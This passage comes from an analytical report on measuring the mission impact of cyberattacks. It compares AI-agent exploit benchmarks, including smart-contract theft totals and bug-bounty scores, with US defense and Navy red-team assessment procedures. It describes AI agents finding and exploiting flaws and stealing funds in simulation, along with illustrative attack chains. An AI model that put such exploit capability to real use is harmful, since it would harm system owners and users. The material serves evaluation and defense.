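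Agents had three kinds of task. They had to find a flaw without being told where it was, exploit a flaw that the testers described, or repair one. For finding and repairing, the dollar score was the sum of the bounties on the flaws an agent dealt with successfully. The best results in May 2025, from models that are now long out of date, were:

- OpenAI's Codex agent with the o3 model found 12.5% of the flaws, worth $3,720.
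- The same agent repaired 90%, worth $14,152, while a version with the smaller o4-mini model also repaired 90%, worth $14,422.
- An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5%, with no dollar total.

Zhang and colleagues say that their totals leave out the potential harm from exploitation, "which is harder to quantify". Reports and repairs have a market price because organizations pay for them, but a bounty program doesn't pay for the damage an attack would do.

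One example is a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let a user delete a project belonging to another organization. The deleted project might be an abandoned experiment or the one a company uses to serve its customers. The bounty is the same in both cases, because Lunary's bounty program paid for knowledge of the flaw before anyone knew whom it might hurt. A bounty also depends on the buyer's budget and how much money it takes to interest researchers. Since these systems are open source, many organizations may run the same faulty code, and the bounty may not grow to match their combined losses.

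Dollar totals can still distinguish agents with the same success rate. Three agents each found two of the 40 flaws, but their bounties totaled $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. The third agent's reports were worth more to the buyers, though it is unknown whether its two flaws would have done more damage.

Experts can also rate a harmless flaw as serious. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench, a smart contract test from OpenAI and its partners, and found at least four flaws labeled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice.

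Part of BountyBench's grading measures something closer to mission effect than its prices do. When an agent submitted an attack in the finding task, the software checked whether the attack had made a server unavailable or deleted data. Those are effects on a function, though nobody in the test was relying on the server.

### Newer models take more

In early 2026, one could still doubt that these skills would carry over to new attacks. Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested had been released. They ran five agents on each attack, and none of the 110 pairings produced a profitable exploit, even though the best agent identified 65% of the flaws. By contrast, the top agent on EVMbench had succeeded in 72.2% of the selected exploit tasks.

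By May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues had run Anthropic's models on 12 contracts from the source SCONE-bench draws on, all of which attackers had exploited since January 1 (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Most of the gap came from two contracts. Only Mythos Preview could exploit the first, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit the second.

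Better models probably explain some of the contrast with Peng's result, but test conditions probably matter too, because models from 2025 had already exploited more than half of SCONE-bench's recent contracts. Peng's agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed for the attack, whereas SCONE-bench's agents start with the source code, the balances and a million units of currency. That preparation may be much of the work of exploiting a contract.

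Cheng and colleagues estimate that the money taken by successive models has been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. The 2025 study estimated 1.3 months. These rates can shift considerably if a model exploits one more contract holding a lot of money. Both studies calculate their margins of error by resampling the models, so the margins don't account for how the trend might have differed with another dozen contracts.

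### From tokens to dollars

The simulator calculates the agent's gain in tokens exactly, but the dollar value is an estimate. If ether's price doubles between two attacks, the same amount of ether scores twice as much in the second. Using the exchange rate from the day of each attack keeps comparisons between models fair, since every model gets the same price, but a total across several years still depends on market prices as well as skill.

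Thin markets are another problem, because selling a large amount of a little-traded token drives its price down. SCONE-bench handles part of this well by crediting an agent only with the ether or BNB it ends up holding, so the agent has to sell other stolen tokens in the copied markets at the falling price. But turning a very large sum of ether into dollars could be harder than the official rate implies, and an exchange might freeze the money. The copied blockchain also has no rival thieves, and no developers who might notice the attack and shut the contract down.

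*V2E* (2026) found that contracts hold so many kinds of asset that fixed rules for checking profit can miss a real gain. Huang and colleagues had to exclude attacks involving tokens they could not price. Also, not every flaw is worth money to whoever finds it. In one case in *EvoPoC* (2026), an automated system triggered an unfair exchange rate but could not turn it into a profit.

Timing can affect the money taken more than any of this. Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, and each model found two new flaws. One contract had a function that was meant only to estimate a user's rewards but also credited the caller with extra tokens. Exploiting it would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June 2025, when more money was available in the markets for that token, but about $2,500 in October, even though the code and the skill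 needed were the same.

This smaller experiment is better evidence of added harm than the headline totals. In the main benchmark, human attackers had already stolen the money, so an AI attacker would have increased the losses only by arriving first or taking more. In this experiment, nobody had yet exploited the flaws. The agents' attacks were worth $3,694 in all, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker independently used the second flaw to take about $1,000. The experiment showed that autonomous theft could narrowly cover its costs with the models of 2025. Mythos Preview's $35 million does not update the profit figure, because it came from contracts already known to be vulnerable.

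### When money measures the mission

For a contract whose only purpose is to hold and exchange its users' funds, the amount stolen is close to a measure of mission effect, but it is incomplete, partly because it ignores how much the service holds. A $1 million loss might only briefly disrupt a service that holds $500 million but close one that holds $1.2 million. Testers could also calculate the share of users' funds that an attack removes and check whether the remaining users could still withdraw their money. The copied blockchain already contains most of the data they would need.

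Xiao and colleagues go further and call their dollar figure a lower bound on the economic impact of AI's broader cyber abilities, since attacks on ordinary software require similar skills. The skills may well transfer, but the money stolen from contracts doesn't measure the damage an agent could do elsewhere. An agent that could steal $3.5 million from a contract might find no money to take from a hospital's network, yet could still force the hospital to cancel operations. The hospital's accountants could estimate the lost income, but they would need more than the balances before and after the attack. They would have to know which operations the staff postponed, which they moved elsewhere and how long the backlog lasted. Their estimate would still leave out how the delays affected patients.

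The US defense department has an economic vulnerability assessment for systems that handle money, and some researchers estimate losses across a whole society. For a system that moves cargo or tracks aircraft, testers have to observe the work itself.

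## The US defense department's adversarial assessment

In an adversarial assessment, the US defense department has an authorized team break into a system while its operators carry out a mission and its defenders try to stop the intrusion. The testers record how far the attackers get, but they mainly want to observe how much worse the mission goes because of the attack.

DOT&E sets the rules for these tests, approves the test plans, and reports the results to Congress and the head of the department. Test agencies, most of them belonging to the armed services, run the tests. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office had 173 systems on its oversight list at the end of September 2025.

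### How the rule developed

DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), a memorandum to the test agencies, required an adequate cyber test to identify all of a system's significant weaknesses and "capture their effect on mission accomplishment". The memorandum defines a system to include its operators and maintainers, their training and their procedures, as well as the hardware and software. So if a clerk notices a false order on the screen and telephones to check it, the system has at least partly withstood the attack, even though its software failed.

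The rule covered every system under DOT&E's oversight that could send or receive digital information, even if only by USB stick. Any system with a two-way connection to an outside network had to go through two phases of testing, first a cooperative search for weaknesses and then the adversarial assessment.

The replacement, DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018), kept the title and the focus on critical missions but put more emphasis on what happens after an attack succeeds. Federal News Network reported that because virtually every system is open to some attack, DOT&E wanted testers to find out how systems would perform in battle after an enemy had temporarily shut some of them down. Behler, the director, said a system needs to "be resilient and be able to recover from a cyber attack". DOT&E monitored more than 70 operational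 cyber tests across 38 programs in that fiscal year.

The current rule is in DoD Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing*, which took effect in December 2024 and canceled the 2018 memorandum. The manual counts cyberattacks, along with missiles, lasers and chemical weapons, among the things a military system has to survive. Testers must use the weaknesses they know of or discover to "attempt to degrade critical mission functions while the users are conducting missions". They must then watch the recovery until the affected system is fully restored. Testers should also represent AI-based threats where relevant, so the rule already extends to AI attackers in principle.

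The Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook followed in February 2025, with more detailed advice on cyber tests. The department also promised joint guidance for operational tests and for developmental tests, which take place while a system is being built. In a June 2023 briefing for CSIAC (2023), a defense department information center, the two offices responsible had presented plans to align their cyber tests.

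No joint guidance appears to have replaced the guidebook as of early December 2026. The newer documents cover only developmental testing. CSIAC (2025) hosted an outline of the next developmental guidebook, and the department, now abbreviated DoW, issued a developmental manual in February 2026 (DoW, 2026). The operational rules may change soon, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would "reexamine and overhaul" its policy, guidance and manuals.

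### Choosing a mission and finding weaknesses

A unit might use a system to plan how to load cargo aircraft, planning 40 loads on a normal day. A tester could attack the system's flight schedules, its cargo weights or its archive of old reports, and the result would depend largely on which one the tester chose.

Testers therefore begin by breaking the mission down into the functions it depends on. DoD requires them to use a mission-based risk assessment, with input from operators, defenders, maintainers and engineers. In the cargo unit, calculating a safe load is mission-critical because an aircraft with a badly balanced load may not be able to fly, while displaying last year's reports is probably not critical. The testers must also consider which adversary actions are most likely and which would be most dangerous, and repeat the assessment as the system, the mission or the threat changes.

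The cooperative assessment comes next. Specialists look for weaknesses openly, with the help of the people who run the system. They read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, scan the network and try to crack passwords. Under DOT&E's 2014 memorandum, they record each attack technique's starting point, whether it worked, how long it took and how difficult it was. A technique is rated low difficulty if someone without formal training or material support could use it, and high difficulty if it requires state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state could provide.

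These records look much like the results that AI evaluators publish. A list of techniques that worked, with the time each one took, would fit easily into a report on one of AISI's ranges. In defense testing, the list is an intermediate product that the attackers use to plan the second phase. DOT&E's guidance on the 2018 memorandum recommends leaving enough time between the phases for engineers to fix the problems found in the first, but not so much that the findings go out of date.

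### Attacking while people work

The attackers in the second phase are a red team, a group authorized to imitate a real adversary. Under the 2014 memorandum, the National Security Agency must certify the team, and the team must try several ways of breaking in that fit what intelligence agencies know about the threat. Once the team is in, DOT&E wants it to exploit weaknesses fully and try to cause mission effects. AISI's Zero Energy test, by contrast, ended once the agent had control.

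The red team can use findings from the cooperative phase if it has too little time for its own reconnaissance. This makes the attack easier in one way, but a real adversary might have spent months studying the network, while tests and exercises often last only a week or two. DOT&E has given some red teams longer access to defense networks before major exercises, according to its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* account of fiscal year 2023. Those teams quietly look for ways in and give what they find to the team that attacks during the exercise.

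The people facing the attack are supposed to resemble the real ones as closely as possible. Representative operators carry out a representative mission on a network with the expected traffic. The defenders include those at the site and those who protect the wider networks from elsewhere. DOT&E also counts administrators and the help desk as part of the environment, which is sensible because an operator who sees something odd on screen may well call the help desk first.

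Suppose the red team logs in to the cargo system with a stolen password and changes the recorded weights of some pallets. A planner may notice that a pallet of blankets is listed at nine tons, or may accept the figure. The defenders may find the intruder in ten minutes or not at all. Any of this can change how many loads leave on time.

### What the testers must record

The 2014 memorandum sets out the minimum data for an adversarial assessment. The right-hand column of this table applies these requirements to the imaginary cargo unit.

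| Stage | Minimum data under the 2014 memorandum | In the cargo unit |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Each attack, its difficulty, the time it took and whether it succeeded | A low-difficulty login with a stolen password works in two hours, and the team alters pallet weights |
| Detect | The time defenders took to detect each intrusion or further step, and how they did so | A planner reports an odd weight after three hours |
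| React | Each defensive action, who took it, how long it took and whether it worked | Defenders disconnect the planning server within 20 minutes |
| Restore | The time taken to restore mission capabilities after each loss | Staff restore the server from a backup in five hours |
| Mission effects | The reduction in existing measures of mission effectiveness, or an expert rating if nobody can measure it | The unit plans 25 loads instead of 40 |

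Appendix D of the 2025 guidebook also has a table of minimum data, ranging from attack vectors through detection and response to mission effects.

The first four rows help explain the last one. A unit that lost 15 loads because nobody noticed the altered weights needs different help from one that noticed at once but had no usable backup. Lost output alone would not distinguish the two.

The guidebook also counts effects that the defenders' own response causes. In the cargo unit, the altered weights might have forced planners to abandon five loads, and the defenders might have forced them to abandon another ten by disconnecting the server. All 15 count, since the cargo is equally late whichever side caused the delay. The defenders may still have made the right decision, because an overloaded aircraft could have crashed. Testers would need to report the two losses separately, or the unit might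 buy better intrusion detection when its larger problem is that it can't plan loads without the server.

DOT&E also requires testers to express mission effects in the performance measures they already use to judge whether the system is effective, so they don't need to invent a special cyber score. If the cargo unit's usual measure is loads planned per day, the cyber test uses that measure too. Commanders already understand it, and a tester can't easily choose a new one afterward to make the result look better or worse.

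When intrusions are scored by their effect on a mission, results from different systems have no common unit. Fifteen lost cargo loads can't be compared directly with a radar that loses track of two aircraft. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing AI attackers, though it matters little to someone deciding whether to fix the cargo system.

Calculating a reduction also requires a baseline. If the unit plans 40 loads on some days and 30 on others without any attack, a drop to 25 on one day is much weaker evidence of an attack's effect than it would be if the unit planned 40 every day. Repeating the test would help, but testers can't reset a military unit the way AISI resets a range, and the unit has other work to do.

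The 2014 memorandum also allows mission effects to include failures to keep critical mission data confidential. If the red team only copies the flight plans, the theft can count as a mission effect even if the unit still plans all 40 loads. This makes sense for armed forces, because an enemy with the flight plans could attack the aircraft the next morning.

### When testers can't attack the real system

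Some attacks are too dangerous for a red team to carry out, such as changing the weights on a real aircraft that is about to take off. Testers can instead use a white card, an event that they declare has happened. For example, they might tell the defenders that an intruder now controls the planning server, then watch how the defenders respond.

DOT&E gives two reasons for using white cards. The system may be too fragile or too important to operations for the red team to continue an attack. Or the red team may have failed to get in, but the testers still want to know how people would react to an intrusion. DOT&E wants testers to use the cards only when necessary and to log the content of each card and when it was used.

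The log is essential because a white card changes what the result means. If the cargo unit loses 15 loads after the testers grant the red team control of the server, the test shows how much depends on the server, but not that an attacker could take control of it. A white card, like the foothold that AISI gives attackers in The Last Ones, lets testers examine the later parts of an attack without showing how likely the whole attack is to succeed.

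A cyber range or simulation can also replace the real system when operational limits or security make a live attack impractical. The 2014 memorandum requires the substitute to be valid and operationally representative, and DOT&E has to approve it. DoD's 2024 manual requires verification, validation and accreditation for any simulation that replaces live tests. Verification checks that engineers built the simulation as they intended. Validation checks that it behaves enough like the real system. Accreditation is the official decision that it is close enough for a stated use. The Navy has its own additional rules for simulated environments.

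For the cargo system, a convincing copy would have to calculate loads the same way and exchange data with the same outside systems. It would also need planners who work as they normally do. A copy of the server alone might be enough to test whether an attacker can alter the weights, but it could not show whether anyone would notice the change.

The owners of the systems for commanding US nuclear forces lack the capacity to run operations and tests at the same time, so DOT&E has sponsored a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems, which red teams can attack once testers have validated it. DOT&E also developed tools that safely reproduce the effects of attacks on the transponders that identify aircraft as friendly. The tools are used on aircraft flying in exercises, so the crew has to deal with the effects although nobody has hacked the aircraft.

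DOT&E sometimes enforces the validation requirement. According to its annual report, it rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy in fiscal year 2025 because there were too few resources to validate and accredit the simulations they relied on.

If neither a live test nor a simulation can measure the effect, independent experts may rate it as minor, major or severe. This is better than no assessment, and an experienced load planner probably has a good idea of what a day without the server would do. But the ratings are coarse, and the experts making them haven't seen the unit try to cope. One might call the loss of 15 loads major and another severe. An expert rating and a measured loss both satisfy the memorandum, though they are very different kinds of evidence.

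### Bringing in auditors

The department added a Cyber Economic Vulnerability Assessment for systems that handle money. The assessment's original rules are in DOT&E's *Cyber Economic Vulnerability Assessments (CEVA)* (2015), which the 2024 manual incorporated and canceled. DOT&E was concerned that an adversary could steal funds or use a financial system to disrupt essential supplies.

The assessment has two parts. In the first, testers work with financial auditing experts to write attack scenarios, ranging from small frauds to losses large enough to hurt the department or the government. A scenario can include pressure on the people who control payments and a diversionary attack that shifts blame to someone else. Attackers and defenders talk through the scenarios in a tabletop exercise, and a red team then tries them on the system. If the team can't break in, it continues as an insider who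 already has access, which serves much the same purpose as a white card.

The red team needs unusual members for this, including one who understands the system's business processes, such as who may approve a payment, and another who knows how to turn control of the system into an economic effect. DOT&E acknowledges that an expert on the system saves the team time, whereas real attackers who didn't know the system would have to explore it first and might set off alarms. Its later guidance calls for an accounting firm as well as a cyber team.

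In the second part, analysts look for signs of fraud in past and current transactions. Software flags duplicate invoices, payments far above a supplier's average, and large purchases split into several orders to stay below an approval limit. Fraud experts, or people who know the data well, then decide which of these are real problems. Even if the fraud they find has nothing to do with hackers, it is informative, because if nobody noticed a duplicate invoice last year, an intruder's false invoice would probably get through too.

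Unlike a smart contract, a military payment system depends on human approval. A clerk may question an invoice, a supervisor may refuse to approve it, or a bank may return the money. An auditor can judge which of these checks would have worked, and so how much of an attempted theft would have succeeded. This estimate is less precise than SCONE-bench's dollar figures, but it accounts for the people who might stop the payment.

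### What DOT&E has published

DOT&E's public findings on mission effects are brief. Some of the clearest come from its Cyber Assessment Program, which sends red teams into major military exercises. Congress directed DOT&E to run these assessments, which began in fiscal year 2003. They examine forces and systems already in service, while adversarial assessments usually examine a particular system the department is buying.

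In the 2023 fiscal year, DOT&E found that relatively simple attacks by radio "caused critical mission disruptions". Such attacks hide malicious data in radio signals and can reach the internal controls of aircraft, ships and vehicles. The finding helps set priorities because it covers both the difficulty of the attack and its effect. An easy attack that disrupts a critical mission deserves attention before a difficult one that does the same.

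DOT&E also found that year that most of the military commands it assessed had effective defenses at the edge of their networks, and that several had become better at stopping red teams before they reached their objectives. Once inside, however, the red teams were "generally successful, at the expense of warfighter missions and objectives". A count of successful break-ins would have shown the improvement at the edge but not how weak the defenses were inside.

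The attacks in these exercises don't directly cause all of the mission effects. Members of the attacking side help the organizers estimate how what the red team did to a computer would have affected the mission, and the organizers then write that effect into the scenario. This is a reasonable way to avoid breaking equipment that the armed forces need, but it means that some of the disruption participants had to act on was a matter of judgment.

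In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face. Six could, two partly could, and four could not, primarily because of cyber weaknesses. Only 30% of systems had passed over the previous nine years. Twelve systems are too few to establish an improvement, because six or more would pass about one time in eight even if the true rate were still 30%. The systems also change from year to year, and the verdicts cover missiles and other threats as well as cyberattacks.

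DOT&E sometimes can't reach a verdict. For the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own cyber operations, DOT&E reported "insufficient data" to evaluate mission resilience under cyberattack. Across the systems it evaluated that year, it rated the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 cases. The limitations it found included networks and subsystems that testers were not allowed to attack.

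A good result can also reflect a weak attacker. DOT&E warned in its 2022 report that shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to imitate nation states. A year later it reported that the department's red teams had lost many of their experienced members. A mission that survives an attack by an understaffed team might not survive one by a foreign intelligence service, or by a capable AI agent that can work on many parts of a network at once.

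Most of the detail that would settle such doubts is classified. In 2023 the Cyber Assessment Program covered nine military commands and four services, and DOT&E prepared a classified report on every assessment. DOT&E also notes in its public summary of the missile defense evaluation that further findings and recommendations are in a classified report.

This secrecy is reasonable, since a report on how to stop a military mission would be very useful to an enemy, but it means outsiders can't check the most important parts of a finding. They can't see which mission suffered, how well the unit performed without an attack, or whether the red team broke in or started from a white card. They also can't tell whether a loss was measured or rated by an expert, or how much of the damage was caused by the attackers and how much by the defenders. AISI's Zero Energy results involve no mission, but the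 figures for how often each model succeeded and how long it took are public. The public account of the radio attacks doesn't include even a rough duration for the disruptions.

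## How the US Navy links a chain of weaknesses to a mission

Outsiders can't read most of the US defense department's detailed cyber findings, but they can read the Navy's instructions for producing such findings. These are in the *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (version 4.0, 2025) from the Navy's independent test agency, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR). The handbook applies to every Navy acquisition program that handles digital data. It explains how testers get from a technical weakness, such as a guessable password, to a judgment about whether a ship could still do its job.

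The example here is an imaginary warship that protects a convoy from air attack. Its radars send data to a track server, a computer that calculates where each aircraft is and where it is heading. The crew uses the server's displays to decide which aircraft to warn off or shoot at.

### From the mission to the components

The Navy's method, mission-based test design, begins with the ship's work, before anyone looks for weaknesses. According to OPTEVFOR's *Operational Test and Evaluation Manual* (2021), testers start from the Navy's standard mission areas, work out what the system contributes to them, and divide that contribution into tasks and subtasks. For the subtasks, they specify the test conditions, the measures of success and the data to collect. On the warship, air defense includes tracking aircraft, which includes tracking each one continuously. Testers might measure the share of aircraft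 that the crew tracks without a break, perhaps in bad weather or a crowded sky.

This work relies heavily on experts in the agency's warfare divisions, who know the missions, according to OPTEVFOR's *MBTD / IEF Checklist*, a step-by-step guide to mission-based test design (MBTD). Someone from the cyber division joins at the start. Testers keep revising the design in a database as they learn more, so a signed test plan is only a snapshot of it.

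A cyber test planner then looks for critical components, the parts whose loss or corruption would harm the mission. The planner usually has a background in computer security and may know nothing about air defense, so OPTEVFOR wants the test director, who is the mission expert, to set aside time to explain it. The planner reads technical documents for clues such as a USB port or the word "controller", then reviews the draft list with people who know the system. For each component, the planner asks what would happen if an attacker degraded it, blocked it or altered its information. At this stage, listing too many components is better than listing too few.

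The warship's track server belongs on the list. It may matter less if the ship has a second server that takes over automatically, unless the same attack would stop both. The planner therefore has to understand the backups as well as the main equipment.

Next, the planner traces the paths an attacker could take from each possible foothold to each critical component. Some paths begin outside the network, such as on the device that updates the system. The planner asks whether that device ever connects to the internet, and whether the crew stores it securely and wipes it before use.

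### Storyboards and what testers record

The red team uses its findings from the cooperative assessment, the open search for weaknesses, to develop attack storyboards. Each storyboard shows how a particular adversary would get from a foothold to an effect on the mission. The adversary may be an outsider who comes in through an external connection, or an "insider" or "nearsider", typically a trusted or semi-trusted person who turns hostile. One storyboard for the warship might show a contractor using a maintenance laptop to reach the track server and freeze the display during an air attack.

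OPTEVFOR wants testers to base their objectives on what a realistic adversary would try to achieve, not on the red team's favorite techniques. The team then chooses how to pursue those objectives. It explores the system, exploits weaknesses and moves to other machines. Taking control of a machine is only an intermediate stage, after which the team tries to degrade or block the mission.

While the team runs the storyboards, the testers gather evidence on three abilities, using the data requirements that DOT&E sets for the whole department:

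- Prevention is the ability to keep an attacker from affecting the system. On the warship, the laptop might refuse the contractor's password.
- Mitigation is the ability to detect an attack that gets through and respond to it. The crew might notice that the aircraft on the display have stopped moving and switch to another radar.
- Recovery is the ability to return to a known good condition, or at least to restore enough capability to complete the mission.

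The handbook also includes a fourth ability, adapting to new threats over the system's life, but OPTEVFOR doesn't expect it to affect how the test runs.

The program office that is buying the system, the owner of the ship or a responsible engineer can declare a component off-limits to the red team, for example because an attack could injure someone or cause permanent damage. After that, nobody may even scan it. A shortage of spare parts is not a sufficient reason, and the program office has to propose another way of evaluating the component. Even so, this gives the office some power over a test of its own product. If it declared the track server off-limits, the alternative might be a study of the server's design, which would show much less about how the crew would cope without the server.

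### One finding from several weaknesses

In most Navy testing, a deficiency is a single problem that affects the mission, such as a radar that overheats. Cyberattacks usually require a combination of weaknesses, so OPTEVFOR defines a cyber deficiency as a weakness, or a chain of weaknesses, that would let an adversary "achieve mission impacts from a specific foothold". "Mission impact" here means mission effect.

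On the warship, the chain might have three links. The maintenance laptop accepts the manufacturer's default password. A network switch passes traffic from the maintenance network to the combat system. The track server runs old software that anyone on its network can crash. No single weakness would blind the ship, but together they would let a contractor do it with a few minutes at the laptop, and the Navy would record all three as one deficiency.

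An AI evaluator could place a flag on each of the three machines or count each link as a step. Either way, an agent that completed the chain would score three. An agent that got through the laptop and the switch but couldn't affect the server would score two, but the Navy would not count its chain as a deficiency because the mission was unaffected. If the server displayed the crew's lunch menu instead of aircraft, an agent that completed the chain could still score three, but the Navy would again record no deficiency.

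The number of deficiencies is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's skill, because it depends heavily on the ship's design. Chains that start from different footholds could also count as separate deficiencies even if they share most of their links. A score based on flags captured or steps completed measures partial success much better.

A finding is easier to interpret when it names the foothold, because a chain that starts at a locked-up laptop poses a different danger from one that starts on the public internet, even if both end at the track server.

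The chain also helps the engineers who repair the system. According to the previous version of OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2022), deficiency sheets include a written account and diagrams of the attack so that the program office can fix or reduce the problem. Changing the laptop's password might break this chain. But another could reach the same server through a different computer, so the repair wouldn't show that the ship was safe. This may be why a test that only confirms repairs can't change OPTEVFOR's verdict from "Not Cyber Survivable" to "Cyber Survivable".

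### The "so what" and its severity

Each deficiency has its own sheet, for which OPTEVFOR's *Test Reporting Handbook* (2021) prescribes five paragraphs: the problem; the test conditions, data and analysis; the mission relation; the conclusion; and the recommendation. The mission relation, or "so what", is usually a single sentence on how the problem will affect the mission. An example for the warship is that an attacker who can use the maintenance laptop will be able to stop the crew from tracking aircraft.

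The conclusion includes a severity rating. A severe deficiency "precludes mission accomplishment". The next three grades are major deficiencies, which have critical, serious or moderate effects on the mission. Minor deficiencies rank lowest and have no significant effect.

For cyber deficiencies, OPTEVFOR adds considerations about how hard the attack would be:

- **Physical access:** What physical security, such as guards or locked doors, would the adversary have to get past?
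- **Credentials:** Does the attack require a special login? If the red team used a manufacturer's default password, is that password public? Was the password easy to guess?
- **Knowledge:** Does the adversary need to know this particular system, or only common operating systems and services?
- **Technical complexity:** Does the attack need custom software, or does public code suffice?
- **White-carded assumptions:** Which of the adversary's abilities did the testers grant instead of making the red team demonstrate them?

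The warship's chain is more worrying because it uses a public password and, let us say, public code, but less worrying because the laptop is in a locked compartment on a guarded ship. If the testers white-carded control of the laptop, that part of the chain remains unproven. OPTEVFOR wants its staff to weigh such points against the effect on the mission but gives no formula, so two competent teams could reach different ratings.

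The single rating also doesn't separate a devastating attack that few adversaries could carry out from an easy one with a more limited effect. Either could be rated a "serious" deficiency, but the first might call for a backup plan and the second for an immediate repair. A commander would have to read the whole sheet to tell them apart.

Ratings of difficulty can also go out of date as AI improves. Attacks that required custom software used to require people who could write it, but in AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra built or repaired its own tools. Navy testers must ask whether new cyber threats have appeared since a system's last test before deciding that it doesn't need another. AI agents with this ability seem to count as a new threat, at least for systems whose ratings depended on the attack being hard to build.

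The 2022 version's list combined knowledge and complexity in a broader question about difficulty. It also asked whether there were signs of an attack in progress and whether the system could then remove the threat and recover. The 2025 list omits that question, though neither list is meant to be complete. The question was useful because a crew can at least look for another source of information if it sees the display freeze, but may shoot at the wrong aircraft if it trusts false tracks.

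### What testers saw and what they expect

The written finding can describe a worse outcome than anything that happened in the test. OPTEVFOR says this is because the red team doesn't carry out destructive attacks and may run storyboards for only some of the possible chains.

On the warship, the team might stop the track server for five minutes and then restart it. The sheet could reasonably include the claim that a real adversary could erase the server and leave the ship unable to track aircraft for much longer. The test supports part of this claim, since the team reached the server and had enough control to stop it. It doesn't show how long the crew would need to rebuild an erased server, or whether they could do so at sea.

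Some of the Navy's mission judgments are therefore predictions, even after a test on a real ship with a real crew. Verb tense helps readers separate these predictions from what testers observed, because OPTEVFOR asks writers to put the sheet's test data and analysis in the past tense and the mission relation in the future tense. For example, a writer might report that "the display froze for five minutes" and infer that "the crew will be unable to defend the convoy."

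### Who decides what

The Navy splits the judgment between people who understand the attack and people who understand the mission. The red team's leader drafts the data analysis, the deficiency sheets and the summary of results. The warfare division must then give input on each deficiency's severity, mission relation and conclusion, and the test director is responsible for writing the mission relation. This split seems right, since the red team can show that it stopped the track server, but an air defense officer can better judge whether the ship could fight with its other sensors.

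The warfare division may have gained a larger role in rating severity. In the 2022 version, the cyber division recommended a rating before the two sides met, but the 2025 version lists severity among the parts of the draft that need the warfare division's input.

Several reviews follow the test:

1. A scoring board checks that the testers collected all the required data, and identifies any limitations or departures from the plan. It should finish within 30 days of the data upload, or 45 for a test of a whole platform such as a ship.
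2. The cyber division's leaders check the drafts for technical accuracy. Nobody should send the drafts to outsiders before this.
3. A working group reviews the data, the deficiencies and the results for each of the main mission questions.
4. The directors of the two divisions review the report, and then the head of OPTEVFOR decides whether to accept its conclusions.

The red team's leader runs the scoring board, so the person who led the attack also leads the first check on its data. The later reviews reduce this problem but are all internal. DOT&E provides an outside check, because OPTEVFOR must send it the required data within 30 days of each test event.

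The program office pays for the test and has an interest in the result. OPTEVFOR lets the program manager comment on draft deficiency sheets and supply more information, but not edit the sheets. This seems fair, because the manager may know that the red team misunderstood a backup system, and the testers should hear about it before they publish.

### Why the Navy distrusts laboratories

OPTEVFOR tells its testers to make every reasonable effort to use the real operating environment before they consider a laboratory or cyber range. Acceptable reasons for a substitute include danger to life, permanent damage to equipment and the lack of an available ship.

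One risk is a false positive, a weakness that exists only in the laboratory. For example, the laboratory's track server might run an older version of the software, and the engineers could spend weeks on a flaw that the ship doesn't have. Another risk is a false negative, a weakness on the ship that the laboratory lacks, perhaps because nobody copied the maintenance network. This is more dangerous, because nobody will record the weakness unless there is a later test on the ship. Laboratory work can also slow the real test, because the red team has to confirm its laboratory findings on the ship before it can use them.

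Human behavior is harder to reproduce. Crew members in a laboratory know that no aircraft is approaching and no convoy depends on them. They may notice a frozen display sooner because they have nothing else to do, or respond more slowly because nothing is at stake. OPTEVFOR warns that this artificiality makes it very difficult to ensure that people respond authentically. Testers who use a laboratory instead of the real environment may therefore be unable to judge how well the system and its crew would cope, or to draw any conclusion about survivability.

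Tests at sea have this problem too. The red team normally visits about 30 days beforehand to meet the operators and brief people at the site, so the crew may well be more alert than usual. But on a ship, the crew at least has its own equipment, procedures and colleagues.

When testers do use a laboratory, the program office has to provide a table of its differences from the system in service. Each row is a piece of hardware, software or a connection, and the columns set out how the two versions differ. The office must also explain how missing or simulated parts change the system's behavior, and whether the laboratory has the system's special protections switched on. For the warship, part of this information might look like this:

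| Component | On the ship | In the laboratory | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track server software | Current version | Previous version | Testers may find a flaw that engineers have already fixed |
| Maintenance network | Connected to the combat system through a switch | Missing | Testers can't find the contractor's route to the server |
| Reports from other ships | Live messages | Recorded messages | Testers can't see how other crews would respond to false tracks |

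Readers can use the table to judge each finding separately. If a component is identical in the laboratory and on the ship, a flaw found in it probably exists on the ship too. A failed attack on the server is weak evidence that the ship's server is secure if the laboratory lacks the network a real attacker would use to reach it.

OPTEVFOR then decides whether to accredit the laboratory fully, accredit it with limitations or reject it. It decides after the test but before signing the final report, although testers should have examined the laboratory's suitability during planning. The test plan must always list the use of a laboratory as a limitation. This limitation may be minor if the laboratory is nearly identical to the real system and a test on the real system will follow. The limitation is at least major if the two differ widely and no such test is scheduled.

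The red team can still use laboratories to prepare, by searching for weaknesses or rehearsing an attack to make sure it won't damage the ship.

### Nine months of planning

OPTEVFOR wants planning to begin at least nine months before a test, and possibly more than 12 months before if the test is of a ship or a global communications system. Getting the documents has historically caused the largest delay. Planners need network diagrams, software versions, firewall settings and earlier test results. Sometimes a manufacturer owns the technical information, and the Navy's contract doesn't entitle testers to see it.

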